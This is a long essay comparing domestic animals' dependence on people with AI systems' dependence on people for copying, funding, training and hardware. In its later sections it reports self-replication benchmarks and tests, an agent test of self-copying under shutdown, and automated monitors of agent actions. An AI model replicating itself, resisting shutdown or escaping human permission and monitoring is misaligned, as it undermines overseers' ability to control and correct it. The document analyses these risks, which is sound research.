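At Laguna, in southern Brazil, wild bottlenose dolphins have fished with people for more than a century. The fishers stand along the bank with nets while dolphins drive a school of mullet towards them. The water is too murky for the fishers to see the fish, so they cast when a dolphin gives a cue, usually a sudden deep dive. Dolphins then hunt among the fish the nets have disturbed and sometimes pull some out of the nets.

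Cantor, Farine and Daura-Jorge (2023), in *Foraging synchrony drives resilience in human–dolphin mutualism*, tracked dolphins and fishers using drones, sonar, underwater recordings and wristbands worn by the fishers. With dolphins present, the odds that a cast caught any mullet were about 17 times higher, and fishers caught nearly four times as many fish. The estimate of 17 is very uncertain, with a plausible range from under 4 to about 300. Timing clearly mattered, since 86% of the 4,955 mullet came from casts that properly followed a dolphin's cue.

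Dolphins help fishers catch more mullet, and the bigger catches aren't just a result of both turning up when there are plenty of fish. Machado, Daura-Jorge and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Synchronous human–dolphin foraging increases fishing success despite prey unpredictability* by counting mullet with sonar over 14 days. Coordination between fishers and dolphins had 2.44 times as strong an effect on the catch as the number of fish did.

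The benefit to the dolphins is less certain, because nobody has directly measured how many fish they catch. Cantor and colleagues estimate that cooperating dolphins survive about 13% better than others, because they spend less time near fisheries whose nets catch dolphins by accident. The dolphins would mostly not miss this benefit if people vanished, since the dangerous nets would vanish too. Some dolphins in the same small population never join in, which is further evidence that the dolphins can live without the partnership.

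Both species would lose something if people stopped taking part, so they depend on people slightly. But the two cases refute the stronger idea that animals cooperate with people only if they need people to survive or breed.

Dependence may still make cooperation last longer, since partners who can do without each other can also stop cooperating. Cantor and colleagues predict that the fishing partnership will die out if mullet keep declining and the fishers and dolphins stop coordinating. Cram and colleagues mention a partnership between people and killer whales that ended partly because one of the most cooperative whales died.

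### What turns need into help

The honeyguide needs people less than a town mouse does, yet it helps them and the mouse doesn't. This is because a honeyguide that guides people gets better wax than one that doesn't, while a mouse gets nothing extra for showing restraint. Help is *targeted* when it goes mainly to partners who have behaved well.

There are two standard ways to direct help to partners that cooperate. In partner choice, an animal seeks out good partners and leaves bad ones. The fishers at Laguna do something like this when they decide whether to enter the water based partly on whether "good" dolphins, those known to cooperate well, are there. In sanctions, an animal stays with its partner but cuts its help or punishes it after bad behaviour. Honeyguides need neither, because being first at the nest is enough to favour the bird that guided.

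Punishing a partner of another species is rare among animals because, according to Lloyd-Jones and colleagues, the punisher has to recognise the cheat, meet it again, and change its behaviour. Honeyguides probably can't punish hunters this way. Each hunter ranges over a large area and deals with many birds, so a cheated bird is unlikely to meet the same hunter often. A household and its dog satisfy all three conditions every day.

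Weimer and Vining show with a simple game how conditional help can sustain cooperation. A human clan and a wolf pack can each share a hunt or hoard the food. If both share, each gets 2 units of food. If one hoards while the other shares, the hoarder gets 3 and the sharer loses 1. If both hoard, each gets nothing. In a single meeting, hoarding pays whatever the other side does. But suppose they meet again with probability *p* after every round, and each shares until the other hoards, then hoards for good. Sharing then earns 2 + 2*p* + 2*p*² + …, which equals 2/(1 − *p*), while hoarding at once earns 3 and then nothing. Sharing is better if

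2/(1 − *p*) > 3, or *p* > 1/3.

The more each side depends on the other, the less it gets once sharing has broken down. Suppose each could then get 1 unit per round alone, instead of nothing. Hoarding at once would earn 3 + *p*/(1 − *p*), and sharing would be better only if *p* > 1/2. If each could get 2 alone, no chance of meeting again would be high enough to make sharing better. So need makes cooperation easier to sustain, but only when help is conditional on the other side sharing. Against a partner that always shares, hoarding earns 3 every round and sharing earns 2, however much the hoarder needs its partner.

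Because wolves didn't reason any of this out, Weimer and Vining also use a version of game theory in which animals inherit their strategies, and the strategies that get them the most food become more common.

Cooperation can also benefit a helper without anyone keeping track of who helped, if the partner's success raises the helper's own. The biologist Gilbert Roberts (2005), in *Cooperation through interdependence*, describes this as having a stake in the partner. Suppose the helper loses *c* units by helping, the partner gains *b*, and each unit the partner gains returns *s* units to the helper. The helper then gains overall if *s* × *b* > *c*. For example, if a dog loses 1 unit by driving off a leopard and saves its household 10, a stake of 0.2 returns 2 units to the dog, for a net gain of 1. A stake of 0.05 returns only 0.5, so the dog loses overall.

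*Understanding cooperation through fitness interdependence* (Aktipis et al., 2018) uses the broader term *fitness interdependence* for how much organisms affect each other's success in passing on their genes. The effect can be positive or negative, and it can be different for each organism. For example, mice benefit when a household stores more food, but the household is worse off when the mice multiply.

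Roberts's inequality compares helping with doing nothing, and leaves out the helper's rivals. If ten dogs live on one village's scraps, all ten gain when one saves the goats from a predator, but only that dog risks being killed. It might do better than if it had not helped, yet still leave fewer pups than the other nine. A stake is therefore most likely to make helping spread if most of the return goes to the helper, as it would for the only dog on an isolated farm, or if villages with brave dogs prosper enough to produce more dogs than other villages. Lo and Zhao point out the same gap for AI between relying on people and gaining from helping them.

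### Premise 1 restated

The original premise was that dogs cooperate because their survival and breeding depend on people. A defensible version is:

*Dogs cooperate with people largely because, over many generations, people's help went mainly to dogs that behaved well towards them, and that help mattered enough to affect which dogs left pups.*

This version can be true even if dogs can live without people, and it is compatible with all four accounts of their origin. Dependence still plays a part, because it made the help worth having.

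The evidence for this version is strongest for working breeds, because people chose the parents for the job, and weakest for street dogs. Bhattacharjee and Bhadra (2020), in *Humans Dominate the Social Interaction Networks of Urban Free-Ranging Dogs in India*, watched twelve groups of dogs in two cities, for a total of 48 hours per group. People started more encounters than the dogs did, both friendly ones, such as feeding and petting, and hostile ones, such as threats and beatings. So people do reward and punish street dogs, but the study wasn't designed to find out whether the friendlier dogs got more of the food and fewer of the beatings, as the restated premise requires.

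A dog's behaviour today comes from its inherited temperament and its upbringing, and neither would disappear as soon as the dog stopped needing people. The selection that kept that temperament common would weaken, but the effects would take generations to appear.

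## What happens to domestic animals when people stop needing them

Dependence between dogs and people is mutual only if people would also lose something without dogs. People in a few places would once have struggled to feed themselves without dogs. Most owners in rich countries today would lose a companion but no income. Domestic animals therefore offer some evidence about how a stronger partner treats a weaker one whose work it no longer needs.

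### How much people needed dogs

Humanity as a whole has never needed dogs, since people lived without them for most of their history. People are facultative partners, meaning they can survive without the other species, and dogs probably are too.

Some societies came much closer to needing dogs. For the Copper Inuit of Arctic Canada, a trained dog's most important job was finding seals' breathing holes in the sea ice. Dogs also pulled sleds, carried packs and helped hunt polar bears and musk oxen. A man without dogs could barely hunt or trap. Weimer and Vining note that dogs continued to pull sleds in the far north even after people had domesticated larger draft animals, partly because dogs can share people's food. Hunters can feed their dogs meat from the hunt, but they would have to find fodder for a horse.

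In most other places dogs were useful but not indispensable. Rwala Bedouin households in the Middle East each had at least one watchdog to guard the tent and camels at night. Hunters in Nicaragua caught more agoutis, which are large rodents, when they took dogs along. Without dogs, these people would have slept worse or eaten less meat, but they had other ways to get by. In one north Indian farming village around 1930, people rarely fed the dogs, which lived on waste and whatever food they could steal.

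Ethnographers' accounts of 144 mostly small-scale societies show a similar pattern. Dogs had more uses in colder climates and where people relied more on hunting, and fewer where people farmed at high densities. They also had fewer uses where people relied more on livestock, which is surprising given how well known herding dogs are. One possible reason is that dogs guarding flocks are away from people and so do little else for them. But the number of uses is a poor measure of need, because it gives a dog's skin as much weight as its help in finding seals, and a society could depend heavily on dogs for one task.

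### Horses and mules after the tractor

Good counts of working dogs are hard to find, but the United States counted its horses and mules both before and after machines took over their work. Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, puts their number at 26.5 million in 1915 and 3.1 million in 1960, a fall of 88%. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, estimate the share of farm pulling power that came from tractors rather than animals. The table combines both sets of figures.

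| Year | Horses and mules (millions) | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.1 | 97% |

The change took decades because early tractors could do only some of a horse's jobs. They could plough, but they couldn't work between rows of growing crops until a general-purpose model appeared in 1924. Rubber tyres, introduced in the 1930s, made tractors better at hauling. In 1940, about four-fifths of the farms that had a tractor still kept horses or mules.

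Horses were also expensive to keep, because they ate whether or not they worked. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a mature farm horse needed about three acres of cropland a year. In 1915, feeding the country's horses and mules took about 93 million acres of crops, besides pasture. By 1960 it took 5 million, and farmers were using most of the freed land to grow food for people, dairy cows and beef cattle. Once a tractor could do the work, a farmer who kept a horse was giving up land that could earn money.

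Farmers could reduce their stock without killing any horses by breeding fewer of them. *Decline of Horses*, a newspaper item from the 1920s, reports that only about half as many foals were born in 1924 as in 1918. By then, 43% of farm horses were at least ten years old and only 11% were under four. Much of the decline therefore came from farmers not replacing older horses, though these figures don't include how many of those horses were slaughtered.

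Horse numbers later recovered as Americans took up riding for pleasure. Kilby estimates the population of horses, ponies, donkeys and mules at about 9.9 million in 2006, more than three times the 1960 figure. The exact size of the recovery is uncertain because counting methods changed. In the early 2000s, three organisations counted 3.75 million, 5.1 million and 9.2 million horses, depending on whether they surveyed farms, ordinary households or people involved with horses. Kilby considers the highest figure the most complete. Over four-fifths of those 9.2 million horses were used for recreation, showing or racing, according to USEF's *Most comprehensive horse study ever*.

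The horse population fell by nearly nine-tenths after people stopped needing horses for work, and it grew again only when people found another reason to keep them.

### A cell that lost its partner

Almost all complex cells contain mitochondria, structures descended from bacteria that began living inside other cells long ago. The partnership is very unequal because most of the mitochondrion's genes have moved into the host cell's nucleus, which gives the host control over it.

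Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, describes an exception in the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides*, which acquired a chemical pathway that made its mitochondrion unnecessary and later lost the mitochondrion altogether. Cells have no affection for their mitochondria, so once the host no longer needed its mitochondrion, nothing else preserved it, even though it depended on the host.

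One organism can't show how often this happens or how long it takes. Nearly all other complex cells still have mitochondria, but this is weak evidence against the lesson, because nearly all of them still need what mitochondria do.

Mohseni uses the cell and the horse to argue that very unequal partnerships last for one of two reasons. Either the stronger partner still needs what the weaker one does, or the stronger partner controls the weaker one's reproduction and keeps it on its own terms. Mohseni cites Kilby for the fall in horse numbers but doesn't mention the recovery that Kilby also describes. The recovery could fit the second reason, since people control most horses' breeding. But that control doesn't explain why people would want more horses, since farmers had just as much of it when they halved the number of foals.

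### Why dogs fared better than horses

The American Veterinary Medical Association's *Chart of the month* estimates that the number of pet dogs in the United States rose 65% between 1996 and 2025, from 52.9 million to 87.3 million. The association's *Pet population continues increase while pet spending declines* puts the number at 80.1 million in 2023 and 89.7 million in 2024. Survey error probably explains part of such a large change, so the long-term trend is more reliable than any single year's estimate.

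Survey estimates of how many households have a dog also differ. dvm360's *AVMA marks National Pet Week* gives the AVMA's figure of 42.6% for 2025, while GlobalPETS's *2010-2025* gives 53%, from a trade association's survey. Both associations find that ownership has grown.

These figures show that people will keep tens of millions of dogs that do no work. But the data begin in 1996, long after most American families had stopped needing a dog to hunt or guard livestock, so they can't show whether dog numbers dipped when that work ended, as horse numbers did.

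Affection is the obvious explanation for why people keep dogs and horses whose work they don't need. The American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024) attributes the horse's survival partly to the way horses "tug at the human heart". The foundation belongs to the American Horse Council, the industry's lobby group, but the claim is plausible. Affection doesn't easily explain why dogs have done so much better than horses in recent years. By the council's counts, the number of horses fell from 7.2 million in 2017 to about 6.6 million in 2023.

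The cost of upkeep better explains that difference. In the Maryland study, only 1.23% of households owned a horse, but another 19.4% took part in horse activities without owning one, and a further 9.85% watched horse events. Owners who belonged to horse associations spent about $19,000 on each recreational horse in 2022, including land and equipment, while other owners spent about $3,100. A dog needs no pasture or stable. New registrations across the main American horse breeds also dropped after the 2008 recession, from an average of about 280,000 a year in the early 2000s to about 105,000 in 2019. People may have liked horses as much as before, but fewer were willing or able to pay for new ones.

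Breeding for appeal seems to affect which animals survive more than how many. While the total number of horses collapsed, breeders produced more Thoroughbreds for racing, and registrations rose from about 2,000 foals a year in the 1920s to more than 50,000 by the late 1980s. The Quarter Horse also spread, and Kilby attributes its popularity to its medium size, easy temperament and low maintenance. Dogs had an advantage because people had already bred many of them as companions, and a small dog can live in a flat. But breeders select for appeal because buyers already want appealing animals, so this explanation also depends on affection.

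Control of breeding lets owners produce more of the animals they want and fewer of those they don't. So the evidence best fits a combination of causes, in which affection gives people a reason to keep an animal and cost limits how many they keep. Nobody has separated these causes experimentally, and dogs and horses differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

### The keeper's terms

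An animal that people like but don't need lives under conditions they set. Owners have many pet dogs neutered, which ends those dogs' family lines even while the breed flourishes. They decide when a dog goes out, whom it meets and how long it spends alone. They may have it put down because it is ill, aggressive or unwanted. Some people in rich countries treat a dog as one of the family for a time and then give it up.

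Usefulness doesn't guarantee kind treatment either. The Nuaulu of Indonesia give their hunting dogs personal names, an honour no other animal receives, but may leave a dog that is injured or hunts poorly to die of neglect. The Saami reindeer herders of Norway kill female puppies that have no prospect of a home.

Even animals that can live without people, such as horses, can end up under human control. Feral herds in the western United States can double in five years because most of their ranges have no natural predators. The federal Bureau of Land Management has been responsible for most of these animals since the 1970s. It limits their numbers to protect the land, which it also manages for cattle grazing, mining, logging and wildlife. Kilby reports that in March 2006 about 32,000 horses and burros (small donkeys) roamed those ranges, 4,000 above the bureau's target, and another 26,000 lived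 in holding facilities. The bureau offers captured animals for adoption and gives some wild horses birth control. On the Maryland part of Assateague Island, the National Park Service uses contraceptive injections to hold the herd at 150 adults.

Those herds and people didn't need each other, but that independence wasn't enough to make the stronger side leave the weaker one alone. People limited the herds' numbers because both wanted the same land.

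### Cowen's canine model

If people take the dog's role in a future partnership with AI, pets are a more encouraging precedent than farm horses. The economist Tyler Cowen develops the idea of thriving by being liked in Marginal Revolution's *The canine model of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly another name for advanced AI), but in his version chatbots are the dogs.

Cowen describes dogs as an existing case of "superintelligence manipulating humans". People buy them meat, toys and advanced surgery, and put up with scratched sofas. Dogs gained all this without force or planning, because selection favoured the friendly ones. Cowen expects chatbots to develop in the same way. People will recommend the chatbots that please them most, companies will market those to more customers, and other companies may eventually sell goods meant to please the chatbots. He asks why people who debate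 AI risk so often assume that humans and AI would have nothing to gain from trade.

Putting people in the dog's place and AI in the owner's gives a hopeful argument about people. A weaker party can be less clever than its keeper, do no useful work and pose no threat, as long as the keeper enjoys having it around enough to accept the burden of looking after it. American pets show that this can support a very large population long after its work has gone. The arrangement can also be stable when the two sides' interests don't match perfectly. Most owners would rather have a dog even if it climbs on the sofa against their wishes.

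People could probably love dogs before dogs existed. Hunter-gatherers' habit of adopting young wild animals suggests this, and women in several societies have nursed puppies. Among the Munduruku of Brazil, women who nursed newborn pups also let them sleep in the family hammocks alongside the children. Human parents need strong feelings for helpless young, and those feelings can easily extend to a puppy. So dogs only had to become better at appealing to people who were already open to them.

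Weimer and Vining raise the possibility that thousands of years with dogs also affected human evolution, perhaps making people more inclined to value dogs' company. If so, dogs helped create the affection they now depend on, which would help Cowen's argument. But living with dogs would more likely have strengthened an existing tendency than created a new one.

This objection only slightly weakens Cowen's own version, because there humans are the ones who have to do the liking. It matters much more when people are in the dogs' position, since nothing guarantees that an AI would have feelings or goals that people could appeal to. Someone would have to build them in, as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton hopes to do with something like a mother's care, or they would have to arise some other way. The result would be a care mutualism whose terms depended on what the AI cared about. An AI that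 valued people's company might still want fewer people, or want them to live differently.

People also could not wait to become more appealing to AI, as dogs became more appealing to people over thousands of years. For people to change in the same way, AI would need to influence which people had children.

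## Whether AI systems can reproduce without people

Premise 2 includes Samuel Butler's forecast that machines would one day reproduce without people's help. For an AI system, "reproduction" can mean several things, and people play a different part in each.

A language model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that a developer produces by training, together with the software that runs them. Anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other file. *SOCK* (2025), a standard test of self-replication, asks for more than a copied file. It requires a separate, running copy that works as well as the original, and it also looks at whether copies persist. A running copy needs a machine, and somebody has to pay for that machine. And a million copies are still the same model, so a line of AI systems can improve only if someone or something trains new ones. Reproduction without people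 would therefore involve three tasks:

1. copying existing weights onto more machines and running them there
2. obtaining the money and accounts that pay for those machines
3. training a successor, meaning a new model with new weights

All three also require chips, power and repair, which still take a great deal of human labour.

### Skill and permission

People contribute to these tasks in two ways. They supply skill when they do something the AI can't. They supply permission when they own the weights, sign the contract or decide which model to run, even if the AI could do the work itself. Dogs can depend on people for either. A bulldog that can't whelp without a vet needs human skill to breed, while a healthy terrier whose owner keeps her indoors needs only permission.

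| Task | Skill that people supply | Permission that people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | Setting up copies on unfamiliar machines and keeping them running | Access to the weights and the machines |
| Paying for machines | Earning money and dealing with suppliers | Bank accounts, contracts and legal ownership |
| Training a successor | Choosing research questions, judging results and correcting the AI's mistakes | Computing power for training, and the decision to deploy |

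People can still withhold permission after an AI has the skill. In April 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the AI company Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview, which could find more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities. In this case, the model's greater skill led people to restrict it more. The US Commerce Department later ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most recent leading models.

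Even an AI model that can't copy itself can spread beyond its developer's control if enough people want to run it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it. As the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes, the developer can then no longer patch or retire those copies. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, puts the best open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

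The withdrawal test gives different results for skill and permission. If people vanished, an AI that needed their skill would be stuck, but one that needed only their permission would not, because nobody would be left to refuse it. Permission gives people leverage only while they are present and able to enforce a refusal. An AI that needs people's skill has a reason to want them alive and willing to work, while one that needs only their permission has a reason to please them but also a reason to evade their control.

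### Copying weights onto more machines

AI models have rapidly improved at the skills needed to copy themselves, at least in tests. *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups, tests whether a model can obtain resources, obtain its weights, run a copy on a new machine, and keep that copy running for a long time. On 11 of the 20 groups, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

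The UK AI Security Institute still thought those models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tasks were simplified, and a model in the real world would have to complete several of them in a row without anyone noticing. If replication took four independent steps and a model had a 60% chance at each, its chance of completing all four would be 0.6⁴, or about 13%. This figure is only illustrative, since a real model might retry a failed step, and some steps are harder than others. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing copies and keeping them running.

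These tests are more informative when a model fails them. The UK AI Security Institute argues that a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but one that can do them all may still be unable to combine them.

In 2026 researchers began testing more of the process at once. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that some models, when told to, copied themselves to other computers in a controlled test. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who was not involved, compared many such test environments to "soft jelly". According to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he told The Guardian that the result might look much less frightening in a real company with even a moderate level of monitoring. A large model's files are also so big that moving them around a company's network would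 attract attention.

Size is less of an obstacle for small models. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) found that stronger models could complete the whole replication process in simplified tests. Small models managed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach the stronger models' level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. A small model that copied itself outside data centres might spread slowly, but it would no longer need people's skill or permission, and no company could switch it off from one place.

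A more cautious review from the same month, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), graded 19 studies on whether they measured what they claimed to, whether they covered all of it, and whether their results would hold outside the laboratory. Only two dealt with autonomous replication, and their findings conflicted, so the review rates the evidence as "speculative". This rating describes the quality of the evidence and isn't a probability. It covers only models available up to mid-2025, so it doesn't count against the 2026 results.

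Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically. Nobody should release a model onto the internet to see whether it spreads, just as nobody can remove all the people from a continent to see how its dogs manage. The 2026 tests weaken the institute's earlier judgement, because they suggest that the strongest models can now join the steps together in easy conditions. They don't show that a model could keep copies running for months while people tried to remove them.

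A model that is able to replicate also won't necessarily try to. When the institute published its trends report, it had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate without a prompt. But a model might copy itself as part of a job that people had given it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test of whether an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks using software tools, would copy itself to keep a service running while an automated process kept shutting parts of it down. In a workplace, the owner of such a system would have given the agent access to the machines without deciding how many copies there should be.

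Most copying today requires no replication skill from the model because people have built systems that start new copies on request, and they use them heavily. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Measured by numbers, AI models already reproduce very successfully, as farm animals do, because people want more of them.

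### Paying for the machines

A copy of a model on a rented machine runs only as long as someone pays the rent. If each copy cost $500 a month to run and earned $400 from online work, the population would shrink, however good the copies were at installing themselves, unless someone made up the difference, as newcomers made up the losses among the feral dogs of the Apennines. If each copy earned $600 instead, five copies could pay for a sixth, and the population could grow without anyone's support.

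People currently pay most of the cost of running AI systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher by agent use was running more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and that the heaviest tenth of users were running more than $7,000 worth. These agents might well be worth the money to OpenAI, but the company receives whatever they earn and decides whether to spend it on more agents.

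RepliBench includes tasks such as passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing power. Where possible, the testers used simulated versions of outside services, including payment processors and cloud providers. A good score therefore shows that a model can follow the steps a customer would take, but not that a real bank would accept it or that it could earn a steady income.

AI systems could depend on people for permission to hold accounts much longer than they depend on them for skill. An identity check establishes who a customer is, and an AI system isn't a legal person, however capable it becomes, so a person or company must lawfully hold the account on its behalf. A change in the law could remove this obstacle without any improvement in AI, and so could a large enough supply of people willing to lend their names.

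People are also handing over parts of this power because they find it useful. The UK AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 public software connections that let AI systems use financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new connections let an AI carry out transactions rather than only read data. The institute counted only public listings and didn't check whether the tools worked as their publishers claimed, but the trend is the kind Butler foresaw. An owner can still close an account that an AI uses if they notice a problem and can do without the AI's work.

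### Training a successor

For a model, training its own successor without help would be very different from copying itself, because the new model would have different weights and might behave differently. The old model would be acting more like a dog breeder than a parent. But this ability would matter greatly for premise 2, because it would let AI systems improve without human researchers. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Jack Clark as saying this would mean that each version of Claude, Anthropic's main line of models, could build the next without human involvement.

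In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, "collaborates", the AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, "leads", it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

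By this measure, as Mint reports, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and either collaborated or led in more than 90%. None of the work Anthropic measured reached level 5, where an AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use with no human involved. Anthropic produced these figures itself from internal records, including Slack messages. The work Claude doesn't lead may include the parts that are hardest for it, so even if the figures are accurate, they don't mean that Claude is a quarter of the way to working alone.

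OpenAI's claim, made the same month, to have an "automated research intern" also relies on the company's own measurements. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for every human workday, though this measures how long they ran rather than what they achieved. People had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output. OpenAI's next target is to have, by March 2028, an automated researcher that could set its own research questions (Fortune, 2026).

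All these figures measure what AI can do with people around (*R*), and we can learn little from them about what it could do without people (*W*). Researchers can get a better estimate of *W* by letting the agents work without help and seeing how far they get.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two research projects that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet published. The agents received the research questions, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two projects are a small sample, and a newer model might do better. Still, this is the most direct evidence on what people contribute to AI research, and it suggests that in mid-2026 agents were limited at least partly by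 a lack of skill, not just a lack of permission.

Kirgis and colleagues chose this method because the usual alternatives assess open-ended research poorly. Tests that a computer can grade leave out most of it, and conference reviewers are overworked and inconsistent.

### How much faster, and how independent

The strongest outside evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. It takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes.

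METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. But according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, human researchers remained in control, and most of the gain came from their use of AI as an assistant. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

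Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR also acknowledged that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which he summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

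Reports from staff are weaker evidence than the benchmark trend. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had warned that a staff survey there provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately. The 12-fold figure also isn't directly comparable with the twofold increase in the pace of progress, because the newest models had been in use for only part of the year.

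Another reason a huge gain on some tasks can produce a modest gain overall is that the rest of the job takes as long as before. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. When AI does half of a job ten times faster, the whole job goes about 1.8 times faster, and speeding up that half further can't raise the overall gain above two. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code.

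A person reviewing an AI's code may catch a mistake that the AI missed, or may simply approve a change that was already correct. If most reviews only give permission, a company in a hurry could drop them and go faster with the same AI. To outsiders, the AI would seem to have suddenly learned to work alone.

Some readers of METR's report expect people's contribution to disappear soon. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts AI less than a year from full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people. He allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. But a doubling of speed is weak evidence that AI can soon do without people, because a team could work twice as fast with AI and still stop completely if its people left.

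### Who decides which models continue

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy its systems. They used that power in the summer of 2026. After a security incident in July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model, because of preliminary evidence about the model's hacking abilities.

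But restricting one model freed resources for others. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the week after the August restrictions, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the fall. People had clearly decided which models got trained but had hardly reduced the total amount of training.

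Keeping the final say also becomes harder for people as the amount of work grows. A monitor checks every action by Anthropic's agents before it takes effect. Mint reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. People chose the rules and can change them, but they can't approve each action themselves at that volume, so their permission could gradually become a formality without anyone deciding to give it up.

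AI models currently depend on people to reproduce far more than dogs do. Most dogs choose their own mates, whereas people decide which AI models to train, how many copies to run and when to retire them.

Open models are the closest thing AI has to village dogs, because their developers can't control what happens to them. But a person still chooses to run nearly every copy, while village dogs breed without anyone arranging it. AI's dependence on people could also change much faster. A street dog's independence depends on abilities its ancestors have had for millions of years, while a new model can gain an ability in one round of training, and an owner can give it access to an account in an afternoon. Even a model with every skill and permission in the table could spread only across machines that already exist.

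## Whether AI will go on needing people for chips, power and repair

An AI that had copied itself onto every machine it could reach would still need those machines to keep working. The withdrawal test here is how long AI systems would keep running, and whether they could replace what broke, if all human labour stopped tomorrow but the power stations, factories and data centres still stood.

### What would stop first

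Most large data centres draw their electricity from a public grid. Operators must balance supply and demand from moment to moment, and power stations that burn gas or coal need fuel that other people extract and deliver. Dams and solar panels could keep generating for much longer unattended, but a data centre would lose their power once a storm brought down the connecting line and nobody repaired it.

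Data centres also make it harder to balance the grid. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* reports that the power flickered in homes from Washington DC to Chicago when a single data centre disconnected from the grid. Training a new model also causes swings in demand, because all the chips work in unison. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) quotes the head of a power company as saying that a gigawatt data centre uses as much electricity as Boston, and that half of this load can come and go every few seconds. These swings strain the equipment, so an AI that wanted its hardware to last could avoid some of the strain by not training new models.

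If the grid failed, communications would be among the early losses. Most telecoms facilities have batteries that last 4 to 8 hours, according to Practical Engineering (2022), while data centres and mobile-phone masts often have generators on site. So a data centre could still be running on its own fuel after losing contact with most other machines, including any robots that AI running there was directing elsewhere.

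Some companies are building data centres with their own power plants, which would end their dependence on the public grid. But Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports doubts about whether these sites are reliable enough to justify their extra cost. A private gas plant also still needs gas and mechanics.

AI already helps monitor and adjust cooling equipment, but a technician still has to replace parts. IEEE Spectrum describes software that detects when a cooling unit is running hotter than its neighbours and predicts when it will need servicing. Other systems adjust the chillers to the weather and to wear on the equipment.

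The servers break down too. A server with eight AI chips draws about 12 kilowatts, so a gigawatt could power roughly 83,000 of them. If one in ten needed a repair each year (an invented rate), technicians would have about 23 to fix every day. Without technicians, software could move work away from broken servers, so the data centre would lose capacity gradually, but a failed pump or transformer could shut down a whole hall at once.

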